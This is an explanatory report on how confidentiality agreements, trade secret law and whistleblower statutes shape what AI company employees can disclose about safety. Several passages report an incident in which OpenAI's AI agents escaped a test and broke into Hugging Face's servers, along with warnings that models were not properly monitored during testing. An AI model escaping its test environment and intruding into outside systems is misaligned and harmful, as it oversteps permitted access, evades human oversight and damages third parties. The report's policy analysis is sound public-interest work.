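Payment is a more obvious problem for Accenture, the consulting company that Anthropic named in September 2026 as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that no company has deployed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on a larger scale than Accenture. In its October announcement, Anthropic said that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend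 on it financially or operationally. This contract is a small part of Accenture's business, but Accenture has plenty of reason to want a good relationship with Anthropic.

Anthropic admits that the arrangement is not ideal and would prefer funding from a shared pool or from governments, but no such system exists yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Until such standards exist, each evaluator has to negotiate its own terms with the company it wants to examine, and a company that dislikes those terms can look for another evaluator.

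A shared standard could at least set the terms that would do developers little harm. An evaluator could have the right to disclose every redaction, the name of any company that withdrew, and any part of the investigation that a company cancelled. None of this would reveal a testing method or a training technique. METR already had the first of these rights at Anthropic, and it also disclosed the cancelled check of computing power. Its Frontier Risk Report shows that companies do not always accept such terms, since METR let them withdraw without public disclosure to get the pilot started.

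Better terms would still leave outsiders relying on an evaluator's judgment about whatever remained secret. Even an evaluator's own staff can be in this position. The day after METR published its study of research speed, Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. She had not worked on the study or seen the unredacted text, so she had to rely on her colleagues' account of what the missing evidence showed.

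## Do confidentiality agreements keep employees from raising safety concerns?

Some of a developer's employees have seen the information it can redact from an evaluator's publications. Confidentiality agreements probably stop many of them from making that evidence public, but are less effective at stopping employees from saying they are worried. A fair number have said so. In the disputes that have become public, employees mostly stood to lose their equity or their jobs. No AI company appears to have sued anyone under trade secret law for disclosing a safety concern.

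### Four ways to discourage an employee

Suppose an employee of the company with the 300 biology questions learns that its newest model got a worryingly high score. The employee could tell a journalist that the company is careless, reveal the score, or hand over the questions.

A non-disclosure agreement would normally forbid an employee from revealing a safety evaluation's questions or the model's score, but would allow an opinion based on public information. A non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise the company, also forbids that opinion if it is critical. Trade secret law does not cover opinions. It would protect the questions, but the score only if a competitor could profit from knowing it.

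A company can also penalize employees who break an agreement, or refuse to sign one, by threatening their vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they have already earned.

| | What it forbids | Whom it binds | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDA | Revealing the information it covers, even if that has no commercial value | People who signed | Dismissal, a court order, damages for the company's loss |
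| Non-disparagement agreement | Criticism, even if it is true and uses only public information | People who signed | The same, plus any penalty in the contract |
| Threat to vested equity | Whatever the agreement behind it forbids, or refusing to sign | Employees who hold equity | The equity, sometimes worth millions |
| Trade secret suit | Improperly acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret | Anyone who knew, or should have known, that it was improper | A court order and damages, up to triple if the breach was wilful and malicious, plus legal fees |

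A company suing for damages over a broken NDA generally has to prove what the breach cost it. That would be hard if the employee disclosed a safety score that no competitor could use. A company that cancels a former employee's equity doesn't have to prove anything at first, because the employee has to sue to get it back. Whistleblower laws override some confidentiality restrictions for certain reports to officials.

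### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign the lifelong non-disparagement agreement OpenAI wanted, which put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). *OpenAI Exodus* puts the equity at 85% of his family's net worth, so losing it would have left the family with roughly $350,000.

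Kokotajlo's refusal did not free him from his NDA. He could say that he had lost confidence in OpenAI, but he could not publish confidential evidence to support that view.

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the exit terms in Vox that May. In a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Piper wrote that the agreement barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or acknowledging that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity. The secrecy clause also prevented people who had signed from warning colleagues who had yet to leave.

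OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X that the company had never enforced the provision and that he had not known about it, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him admitting that he should have known.

The terms may not have been enforceable. *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that contract law generally doesn't let one side add new terms without promising something in return. Employees' original contracts reportedly mentioned only a general release, in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the company. The post's author had not seen the contracts or researched California law.

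Even an unenforceable threat can keep employees quiet if challenging it in court is expensive. If Kokotajlo had thought he had an 80% chance of winning, he would still have faced an expected loss of $400,000 (20% of $2 million), more than everything else his family owned.

OpenAI soon wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also released people from their non-disparagement agreements, except those in which OpenAI had made the same promise in return. A comment in *OpenAI Fallout* raised the suspicion that OpenAI had left some people out, since anyone still under the agreement could not say so. The release seems to have been wide, although some people who had signed before 2019 had to ask for it.

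### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising their concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They added that ordinary whistleblower protections did not help much, because those protections focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

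The letter asked AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover risk-related criticism, and to stop threatening people's equity over such criticism. It also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and for employees to be free to raise concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets. Finally, it asked companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

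The signatories therefore accepted trade secret protection as a limit on ordinary public criticism. Their request for a last resort is less clear, because it covers "risk-related confidential information" without mentioning trade secrets. It might let an employee publish a valuable testing method, or it might only let them publish a test score.

On July 1, one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, about a complaint they had filed against OpenAI. The SEC has rules against agreements that discourage people from raising concerns with regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The whistleblowers could therefore challenge the wording of OpenAI's contracts without showing that any model was dangerous.

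KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a law firm's press release, alleged that OpenAI's contracts stopped employees from taking safety concerns to federal regulators. According to WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks*, the whistleblowers said employees needed OpenAI's consent to disclose information to federal authorities and had to give up their right to whistleblower awards. If so, these terms went well beyond protecting trade secrets from competitors. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on August 1 that the agreements might be stifling legally protected reports.

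### What companies have promised since

In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. That month Anthropic promised in its safety framework that non-disparagement clauses would not stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clauses existed. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report certain dangers internally. That rule should cover Google, Meta and probably xAI as well.

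These changes make it safer to criticise a company or warn its managers. But they leave ordinary NDAs in place, so an employee who wants to make an internal test result public still needs the company's permission or the protection of a whistleblower law.

### Disputed dismissals

A company can also fire an employee without going to court. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024. According to the account summarised in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner had written a memo criticising OpenAI's cybersecurity and shared it with the board after a major security incident. He said that OpenAI reprimanded him for this and then looked for a reason to fire him, and that the alleged leak contained nothing confidential. Mowshowitz cautioned that this was only one side of the story,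 but noted that OpenAI had not responded after more than a week.

In early 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, write that OpenAI fired her within weeks of her objections and that she had also raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised, and that she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

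Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and its parent company SpaceX in June 2026. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports Kim's claim that his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected his proposals for safety measures and fired him just before he was to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

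The case most relevant to confidentiality is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, reported on October 1, 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

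OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not say what each person had done (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

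Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak said separately that OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. According to the letter, he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and said he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang said OpenAI blamed her for reading an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message.

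Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the firings on October 29. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, their letter says OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Disappearing messages would make it harder for OpenAI to learn what the researchers had shared, but they do not show that anyone shared a secret. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. The lawmakers asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

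If the researchers are right, their former colleagues are at risk because the rules are unclear. An employee who can't tell whether OpenAI allows a conversation with METR may avoid it, even if OpenAI would have approved. Employees who follow OpenAI's policies have less to fear if the company is right. OpenAI could reassure them by stating which kinds of contact it permits, as the researchers asked, without revealing any secrets.

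Outsiders cannot tell from the public accounts whether any of these dismissals was retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues point out that this uncertainty affects other employees. The mere possibility that OpenAI punished someone for speaking up may deter others from doing so.

### What trade secret suits have been about

xAI's suit against OpenAI is typical of the industry's trade secret disputes over employees, in that it concerned what a competitor might gain. Judge Lin first dismissed it in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her finding that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who had left for it at around the same time.

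xAI's revised complaint centred on one former senior engineer, Xuechen Li. Lin ruled in June that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information about Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). xAI has also sued Li personally, and he denies wrongdoing, as The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed by US judge* notes.

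The suit against Li shows that an AI company will take an employee to court. But a company would gain less from suing someone who had disclosed a safety concern, because it might struggle to show a commercial loss and the suit would draw attention to the concern.

The apparent absence of such suits doesn't prove that the law has no effect. If the threat of triple damages kept every employee quiet, there would be nobody to sue. A company could also send a threatening letter or reach a private settlement without leaving any public record.

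### Why silence is hard to measure

Researchers can count the employees who speak publicly, but not those who would have spoken if they had felt free to. Suppose 100 employees of a company have a serious concern and 10 of them go public. Outsiders would see the same 10 people whether the other 90 were all content to raise the matter with a manager or 20 of them would have gone public without an NDA. In the first case the agreement has silenced nobody, and in the second it has silenced two-thirds of the potential speakers.

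Surveys help only if enough people answer. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees respond, and 40 of them say they have kept quiet about a safety concern because of a confidentiality agreement. That is 20% of respondents, but the figure for the whole company could be anywhere from 4%, if none of the non-respondents kept quiet, to 84%, if all of them did. The most frightened employees may also be the least likely to respond. Under OpenAI's old exit terms, a former employee could not have confirmed that the agreement existed.

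OpenAI's reversal on its exit agreements in May 2024 allows a rough comparison of what the same people said before and after. *OpenAI Exodus* reports that William Saunders, who had worked on the Superalignment team, resigned that February and answered "no comment" when asked why. In June, after OpenAI had begun releasing people from their agreements, he signed the "Right to Warn" letter under his own name. We would expect this if the exit terms had kept him quiet, but he may also have found it easier to speak as part of a group.

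Other signatures on the letter suggest that some employees feared losing their jobs. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. All four current employees stayed anonymous, compared with two of the seven former employees. Exit agreements cannot explain this difference, because current employees had not yet signed one. The letter also says that some signatories feared retaliation. These numbers are too small for a precise estimate, and the signatories were not typical employees.

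Many insiders have nevertheless criticised AI companies in public. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a letter that got more than 100 million views within days (The News International, *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress*, 2026). Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). Lawmakers responded by calling for new rules, and the speaker of New York's city council asked Coxon to testify. In early 2026, an OpenAI researcher resigned over the company's plans for advertising and explained why in the New York Times.

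General warnings can be influential without revealing any secrets, and an NDA would not normally forbid them. The number of people who make them is therefore a poor measure of whether NDAs hold back evidence. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found few specific allegations when the "Right to Warn" signatories went public. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying news coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories may have known of nothing worse, or their NDAs may have kept them from describing what they knew.

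Some employees raise specific concerns internally, and the company doesn't act on them. Constantin reports that months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Confidentiality did not stop that warning, but it may have kept the public from hearing it until after the incident.

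Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This slightly overstates their control, since METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident and journalists learned of the earlier warning. But METR depended on OpenAI for access, and the journalists needed people willing to talk.

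### How much of the pressure comes from trade secret law?

Trade secret law probably has little direct effect on employees who want to express an opinion or report a concern internally. It matters more to people who want to publish documents. An employee who leaked the biology questions could face a claim for the whole value of the test, and so might a newspaper that knowingly received them.

Trade secret law also indirectly encourages companies to make every employee sign an NDA and to punish those who break it, because it protects only information that a company takes reasonable measures to keep secret. However, it does not require companies to forbid criticism or to keep employees from speaking to regulators, so OpenAI's exit agreements went much further than the law required.

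The NDA is probably the main legal obstacle to sharing specific evidence, because it covers more than trade secret law does. At OpenAI, equity probably discouraged criticism more than the NDA did until May 2024. Equity can also discourage criticism without any agreement, since an employee who owns part of a company loses money if a warning lowers its value.

The risk to an employee's career would remain even if Congress abolished trade secret protection. OpenAI cited its own information policies to justify the October dismissals, and it did not have to prove in court that the researchers had revealed a trade secret. Fear of dismissal therefore seems to deter current employees more than fear of a trade secret suit.

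An exception for safety information in employees' NDAs would probably do more for public knowledge than changing trade secret law alone. With an exception for test results, the employee in the biology example could reveal the worrying score, which competitors could hardly use. Publishing the test questions would still risk a trade secret suit and might help someone make a weapon.

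## Which disclosures do whistleblower laws protect?

American whistleblower laws mainly protect employees who report suspected lawbreaking to managers or officials. A few also protect employees who report a serious danger even if no law has been broken. Telling an outside evaluator or a journalist is much riskier, although European and British law sometimes allow it.

Suppose an employee who helps run the 300 biology questions gets a result suggesting that the company's newest model could help a novice make a weapon capable of killing thousands of people. The company has not released the model or published the result, and has broken no law. If she tells someone, the company might sue her under trade secret law, sue her for breaking her NDA, or fire her. A law that protects her from one of these may not protect her from the others.

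### The immunity in federal trade secret law

The DTSA gives whistleblowers immunity from claims under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose the secret in confidence to an attorney or to a federal, state or local official, "either directly or indirectly" (Justia's copy of the statute, *Exceptions to prohibitions*). The official text on GovInfo, the US government's publishing site, adds that the person's only purpose must be to report a suspected breach of the law or help investigate one. People can also include a trade secret in a court filing if they file it under seal, which keeps it from the public. An employee who sues over retaliation can use the secret in that case on similar terms.

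Before 2016, federal law exempted only reports to a government body with authority over the suspected violation. Employees no longer have to work out which agency has that authority, which helps in AI, where this is often unclear.

The immunity does not help the employee in the example if she suspects only a danger. It would apply if she suspected that the company had materially misled the public about the model's catastrophic risks, which California's SB 53 prohibits. State transparency laws therefore make the federal immunity more useful by creating new duties that a company can breach.

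Even then, the immunity covers only trade secret claims, so the company could still fire her or sue her for breach of contract unless another law prevented it. The officials presumably have to be American, so she probably could not rely on the immunity if she sent a trade secret to the EU's AI Office, even if the company had broken the AI Act.

Any contract with an employee or contractor that covers confidential information must describe the immunity or refer to a policy on reporting suspected violations. An employer that does neither cannot recover legal fees or the extra damages for wilful misappropriation from that person. If the disclosure cost the company $10 million, the most it could win would fall from $30 million plus fees to $10 million, which would still ruin most employees.

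### How courts have applied the immunity

The first reported decision was *Unum Group v. Loftus*. Unum sued Timothy Loftus over documents he had taken from its offices. According to *Federal Court Rejects Defend Trade Secrets Act Whistleblower Immunity Defense* (2016), Loftus asked the court to dismiss the claims because he had given the documents to his lawyer to report and investigate a violation of law.

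In December 2016, a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss Unum's trade secret claim against Loftus. The judge treated whistleblower immunity as an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to establish. National Law Review's *First Circuit Court Clarifies Immunity Defense Burden Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* reports that Loftus had not filed a lawsuit about Unum's alleged wrongdoing, nobody had examined how significant the documents were, and the judge could not tell whether Loftus had given all of them to his lawyer. Lexis Legal News (2016) reports that the judge also ordered Loftus to return the documents and destroy any copies.

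CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) argues that this defeats the purpose of the immunity, which was to spare whistleblowers the expense and strain of defending a lawsuit. Even an employee who wins after two years of litigation has had to bear both. But the judge could hardly accept Loftus's account without evidence, because a thief could also claim to have been consulting a lawyer. An early hearing limited to the immunity might have been fairer to both sides.

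Another employee, Young, gave Argos's documents to his lawyer, who filed a whistleblower suit for him. Argos alleged that much of the material was unrelated to that suit. Mondaq's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update Court Addresses Immunity Defense* explains that the court therefore could not dismiss Argos's trade secret claim at the outset.

An employee did better at this stage in a second early case, which Foley & Lardner's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* compares with *Loftus*. The paper suggests that Loftus might have succeeded if he had answered the complaint before asking for judgment, because the judge could then have considered more than Unum's version of events.

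It is unsettled whether the immunity covers taking documents as well as disclosing them. Troutman (2019) considers an employee who downloads thousands of files onto a thumb drive and then claims immunity, and warns against assuming that the claim would succeed. The statute grants immunity for "the disclosure of a trade secret" and does not mention acquiring one. It also does not protect unlawful access to material "by unauthorized means".

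The employee in the example would therefore be safer describing a score she saw in the course of her work than copying the whole evaluation suite. Copying more than she needs would also make it harder for her to argue that reporting was her only purpose. But an official may find a score easier to dismiss without supporting documents.

### Who can report what under SB 53

The text of SB 53 in AGORA bars a developer from punishing a "covered employee" for making certain reports, or from using a contract or policy to prevent those reports. Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

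The employee who runs the biology test almost certainly qualifies, but it is less clear who else does. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, notes that a court could include everyone who works on information security or only the team that handles catastrophic risks. Contractors and outside evaluators do not qualify, although a court might treat a contractor who works full-time for one company as an employee.

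A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information shows one of these. The threshold for catastrophic risk, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, applies to each incident separately. If a model was likely to help many separate criminals kill a few people each, the deaths might total hundreds without any one incident meeting the threshold.

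SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. The law does not protect public disclosure, even if the danger is imminent.

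Other employees have to rely on an older California law, which covers all industries but protects only reports of suspected violations. SB 53 expands what they can report by making some safety failures violations. For example, any employee can now tell the attorney general that a large developer is not following its own published safety framework.

Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees to make reports. The company has to update the person who made a report each month on its investigation, and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. LawAI thinks companies could often work out who made a report, particularly if only a small safety team has access to the system.

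SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her, the company has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her without the report. A court can also order temporary relief during the case, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation, which is at most 0.002% of a large developer's annual revenue. A lawsuit by the employee is therefore the greater deterrent.

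SB 53 protects reports of lawful dangers as well as violations of law, but the DTSA immunity requires a suspected violation. If the employee gave the attorney general a trade secret that revealed only a lawful danger, the company could argue that she had misappropriated it under federal law. A court might treat such a lawsuit as illegal retaliation, and a score alone may not be a trade secret. The question has apparently never come before a court.

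### The late amendments to SB 53

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected more people. An analysis by the California Legislature described protections for contractors as well as employees. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news organisation, reports that the drafts also covered board members and corporate officers. Legislators narrowed the definition of who was protected between September 2 and 5, 2025, a few weeks before the governor signed the bill. An expert panel appointed by the governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

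The Signals Network, which supports tech-industry whistleblowers, said the narrower scope threatened transparency. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said an employee would now need "a crystal ball" to predict that a problem would cause enough damage.

A later analysis by the California Legislature lists Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, as one of the bill's three sponsors. Encode's Sunny Gandhi defended the amendments, saying that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies. He added that leading developers "want to make sure that their trade secrets are protected". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called it a bold step because it protects reports about practices that may be legal. His staff did not answer questions about who had asked for the amendments.

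Gandhi's account is unusually direct evidence that concern about trade secrets can weaken a law meant to encourage disclosure. But that concern is not a very good reason to exclude contractors. Protected reports go only to officials and people inside the company and are exempt from the state's public records law, so a contractor who describes a dangerous test result to the attorney general has not given it to a competitor. The risk of unfair lawsuits is a better reason for caution, since each additional person protected could claim that the company fired them for reporting.

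SB 53 lets covered employees report a danger from a "foreseeable and material risk", so the employee in the example does not have to wait until someone is hurt or prove that her prediction is correct. The San Francisco Public Press goes too far in saying that the law mostly protects employees only after harm has occurred. It reasons that three of the four types of critical safety incident involve actual harm, but those incidents mainly help define which employees are covered.

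New York relies on its general whistleblower law, which protects employees who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to LawAI, a risk of significant harm to one person can meet this standard.

### Reports to financial regulators

Since 2011, SEC Rule 21F-17 has prohibited companies from impeding anyone who wants to tell the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act over the wording of a contract without showing that the contract silenced anyone. In 2015, the engineering company KBR agreed to pay $130,000 over a form that told witnesses in internal investigations to get permission from the company's lawyers before discussing the investigations, although the SEC knew of nobody the form had stopped from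 contacting it.

The rule also applies to privately held companies. In 2023 one of them, the energy company Monolith Resources, paid $225,000 because its exit agreements made employees give up their right to whistleblower awards. In 2024 anonymous whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements contained a similar term.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* points out that employees of publicly traded AI companies may have further protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act prohibits retaliation against employees who report fraud against shareholders or violations of SEC rules.

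These rules cover a report about AI safety only if it also concerns investors. The employee's test result would not be enough by itself, but it might be if the company had told investors that no test had found such a danger. When companies discuss the risks of their models in securities filings, as Anthropic did in November 2026, their employees can compare those statements with what they know.

### The European Union

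Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive requires courts to dismiss a trade secret claim against someone who revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. The article does not limit whom the person can tell, so it can protect a disclosure to a journalist.

It is unsettled whether a dangerous test result at a law-abiding company counts as wrongdoing. "Wrongdoing" presumably covers more than illegal activity, since the directive lists both. A company that hid the result and released the model would fit the term better than one still deciding what to do.

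Article 5 also protects freedom of expression, which can cover information about lawful conduct. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an employee of the accounting firm PwC. A Luxembourg court had fined him €1,000 for giving a journalist confidential tax documents about multinational companies. The human rights court, which is separate from the EU but influences its courts, accepted that whistleblowing can concern lawful conduct if the conduct matters enough to public debate. It also weighed the public interest against the harm to PwC and its clients. An employee who holds a test result that reveals a danger could make the same argument, but might not win.

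The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people from dismissal and lawsuits. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees and people who work for suppliers. They must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach of certain EU laws. The AI Act has been one of those laws since August 2, 2026.

A report that meets the directive's conditions is lawful even if it contains trade secrets, provided the whistleblower reasonably believed that revealing them was necessary to expose the breach. The directive also protects people who acquire information in order to report it, unless acquiring it was a crime in its own right. European law is therefore clearer than the DTSA about whether whistleblowers can take documents. Officials who receive a trade secret can use or disclose it only as needed to follow up the report.

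People can report internally or go straight to the authorities. They can go public if the authorities have not acted within three months, or six in justified cases. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the breach is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with it properly.

But even an imminent danger has to involve a breach. This requirement is less of an obstacle for AI because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that released the model in the example without better safeguards might be breaking that law. The directive covers breaches that are very likely to happen, so it could protect the employee before the release if she had good evidence of what the company planned.

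An employee's protection depends largely on where she works. EU countries apply the whistleblower directive through their own laws, which a California court would not necessarily follow. An employee in San Francisco who reported to the AI Office could have neither the American immunity nor the European protection.

### The United Kingdom

British law protects workers who report danger as well as lawbreaking. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker can disclose information if she reasonably believes that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a likely danger to someone's health or safety. Any contract term that forbids a protected disclosure is void.

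In Britain, a whistleblower can take her concerns to her employer, or to a lawyer when seeking legal advice. She can also tell certain regulators about matters within their remit, but the country has no general AI regulator, so it may be hard to know which to choose. She can tell a journalist under stricter conditions. She must believe the information is substantially true, act reasonably, and not act for personal gain. Usually she must also have raised the matter already, or have reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up, though the law relaxes this requirement if the problem is exceptionally serious.

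It is unclear whether the law protects disclosures about improbable harms. In *Kraus v. Penna* (2003), a case about a possible breach of a legal duty, an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not. If the evidence suggests a 5% chance that the model will contribute to a mass killing, a tribunal might decide that harm is not likely, or that anyone exposed to such a risk is already in danger.

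English courts can also refuse to protect confidential information when disclosure is in the public interest. The closest precedent for the biology example is *Lion Laboratories v. Evans* (1984). Two former employees of a company that made breath-testing machines gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the machines' accuracy. Police used the machines to gather evidence against drivers. The Court of Appeal allowed publication because inaccurate machines could lead to wrongful convictions, even though the company had not necessarily done anything wrong.

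### Danger without lawbreaking

Laws that protect only reports of violations don't cover warnings about dangerous conduct that legislators have not yet prohibited, as is often the case in AI. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might escape from its test and reach Hugging Face's systems, as happened in July 2026. If the employee had warned a government agency beforehand, it is unclear whether any law would have prevented OpenAI from retaliating. After the escape, a violation would have been easier to identify, but a report would have been less useful.

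Protecting disclosures about danger also means employees don't have to make legal judgments. The person who runs a biology test can probably judge whether a model is dangerous, but may not know whether releasing it would break a particular section of a state law.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from a law that has protected federal government employees for decades. Courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* that a shortage of officers was making a parkway less safe. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the law protected her statement, without requiring proof that the shortage was illegal. Disclosing a high score on a specific weapons test is much more likely to be protected than expressing a vague fear that AI might end badly, which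 would probably be too general.

A danger standard makes disputes less predictable. A company can read a statute and know what it prohibits, but reasonable experts may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. This is a fair reason to direct such reports to officials who can keep them confidential, but a weaker reason to exclude them from protection altogether.

### Proposals in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend the danger standard to AI companies nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It went to a Senate committee, and Bill Sponsor's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), showed no further action as of May 2026.

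The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law connected with AI, or security failures that might let someone steal the most advanced technology. It would also protect those who report "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security. The memo about OpenAI's cybersecurity that Leopold Aschenbrenner says he wrote would probably count as a report of a security failure.

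Employees could take these reports to a manager, a regulator, law enforcement or a member of Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation would first file a complaint with the Labor Department and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include getting the job back and double the lost pay. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

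LawAI considers the ability to report a danger without identifying a violation the most important improvement over existing law. But the wording requires a failure to respond as well as a danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, object that the employee might have to prove both, and that the company could claim almost any response was appropriate. In the biology example, the company might say it had scheduled a meeting about the result. They recommend deleting the failure-to-respond requirement.

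The bill does not mention trade secrets. It protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. The DTSA immunity does not cover disclosing a trade secret about a danger that breaks no law, so a company could argue that such a disclosure was not lawful. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to any disclosure the bill protects.

The bill would also leave out staff at outside evaluators. It defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work, and METR does not accept money from AI companies. This policy makes METR more independent but would leave its staff without protection from a developer's retaliation. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone to whom a developer has given non-public access under a written agreement. They would also protect public disclosure if other reports had failed or were futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious.

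Gitau and colleagues propose other changes that would make the bill a stronger deterrent, including a rule against impeding reports like the SEC's, explicit protection for equity, and a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation. They also suggest fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue. A company with revenue of $500 million could be fined up to $5 million, compared with $10,000 in California.

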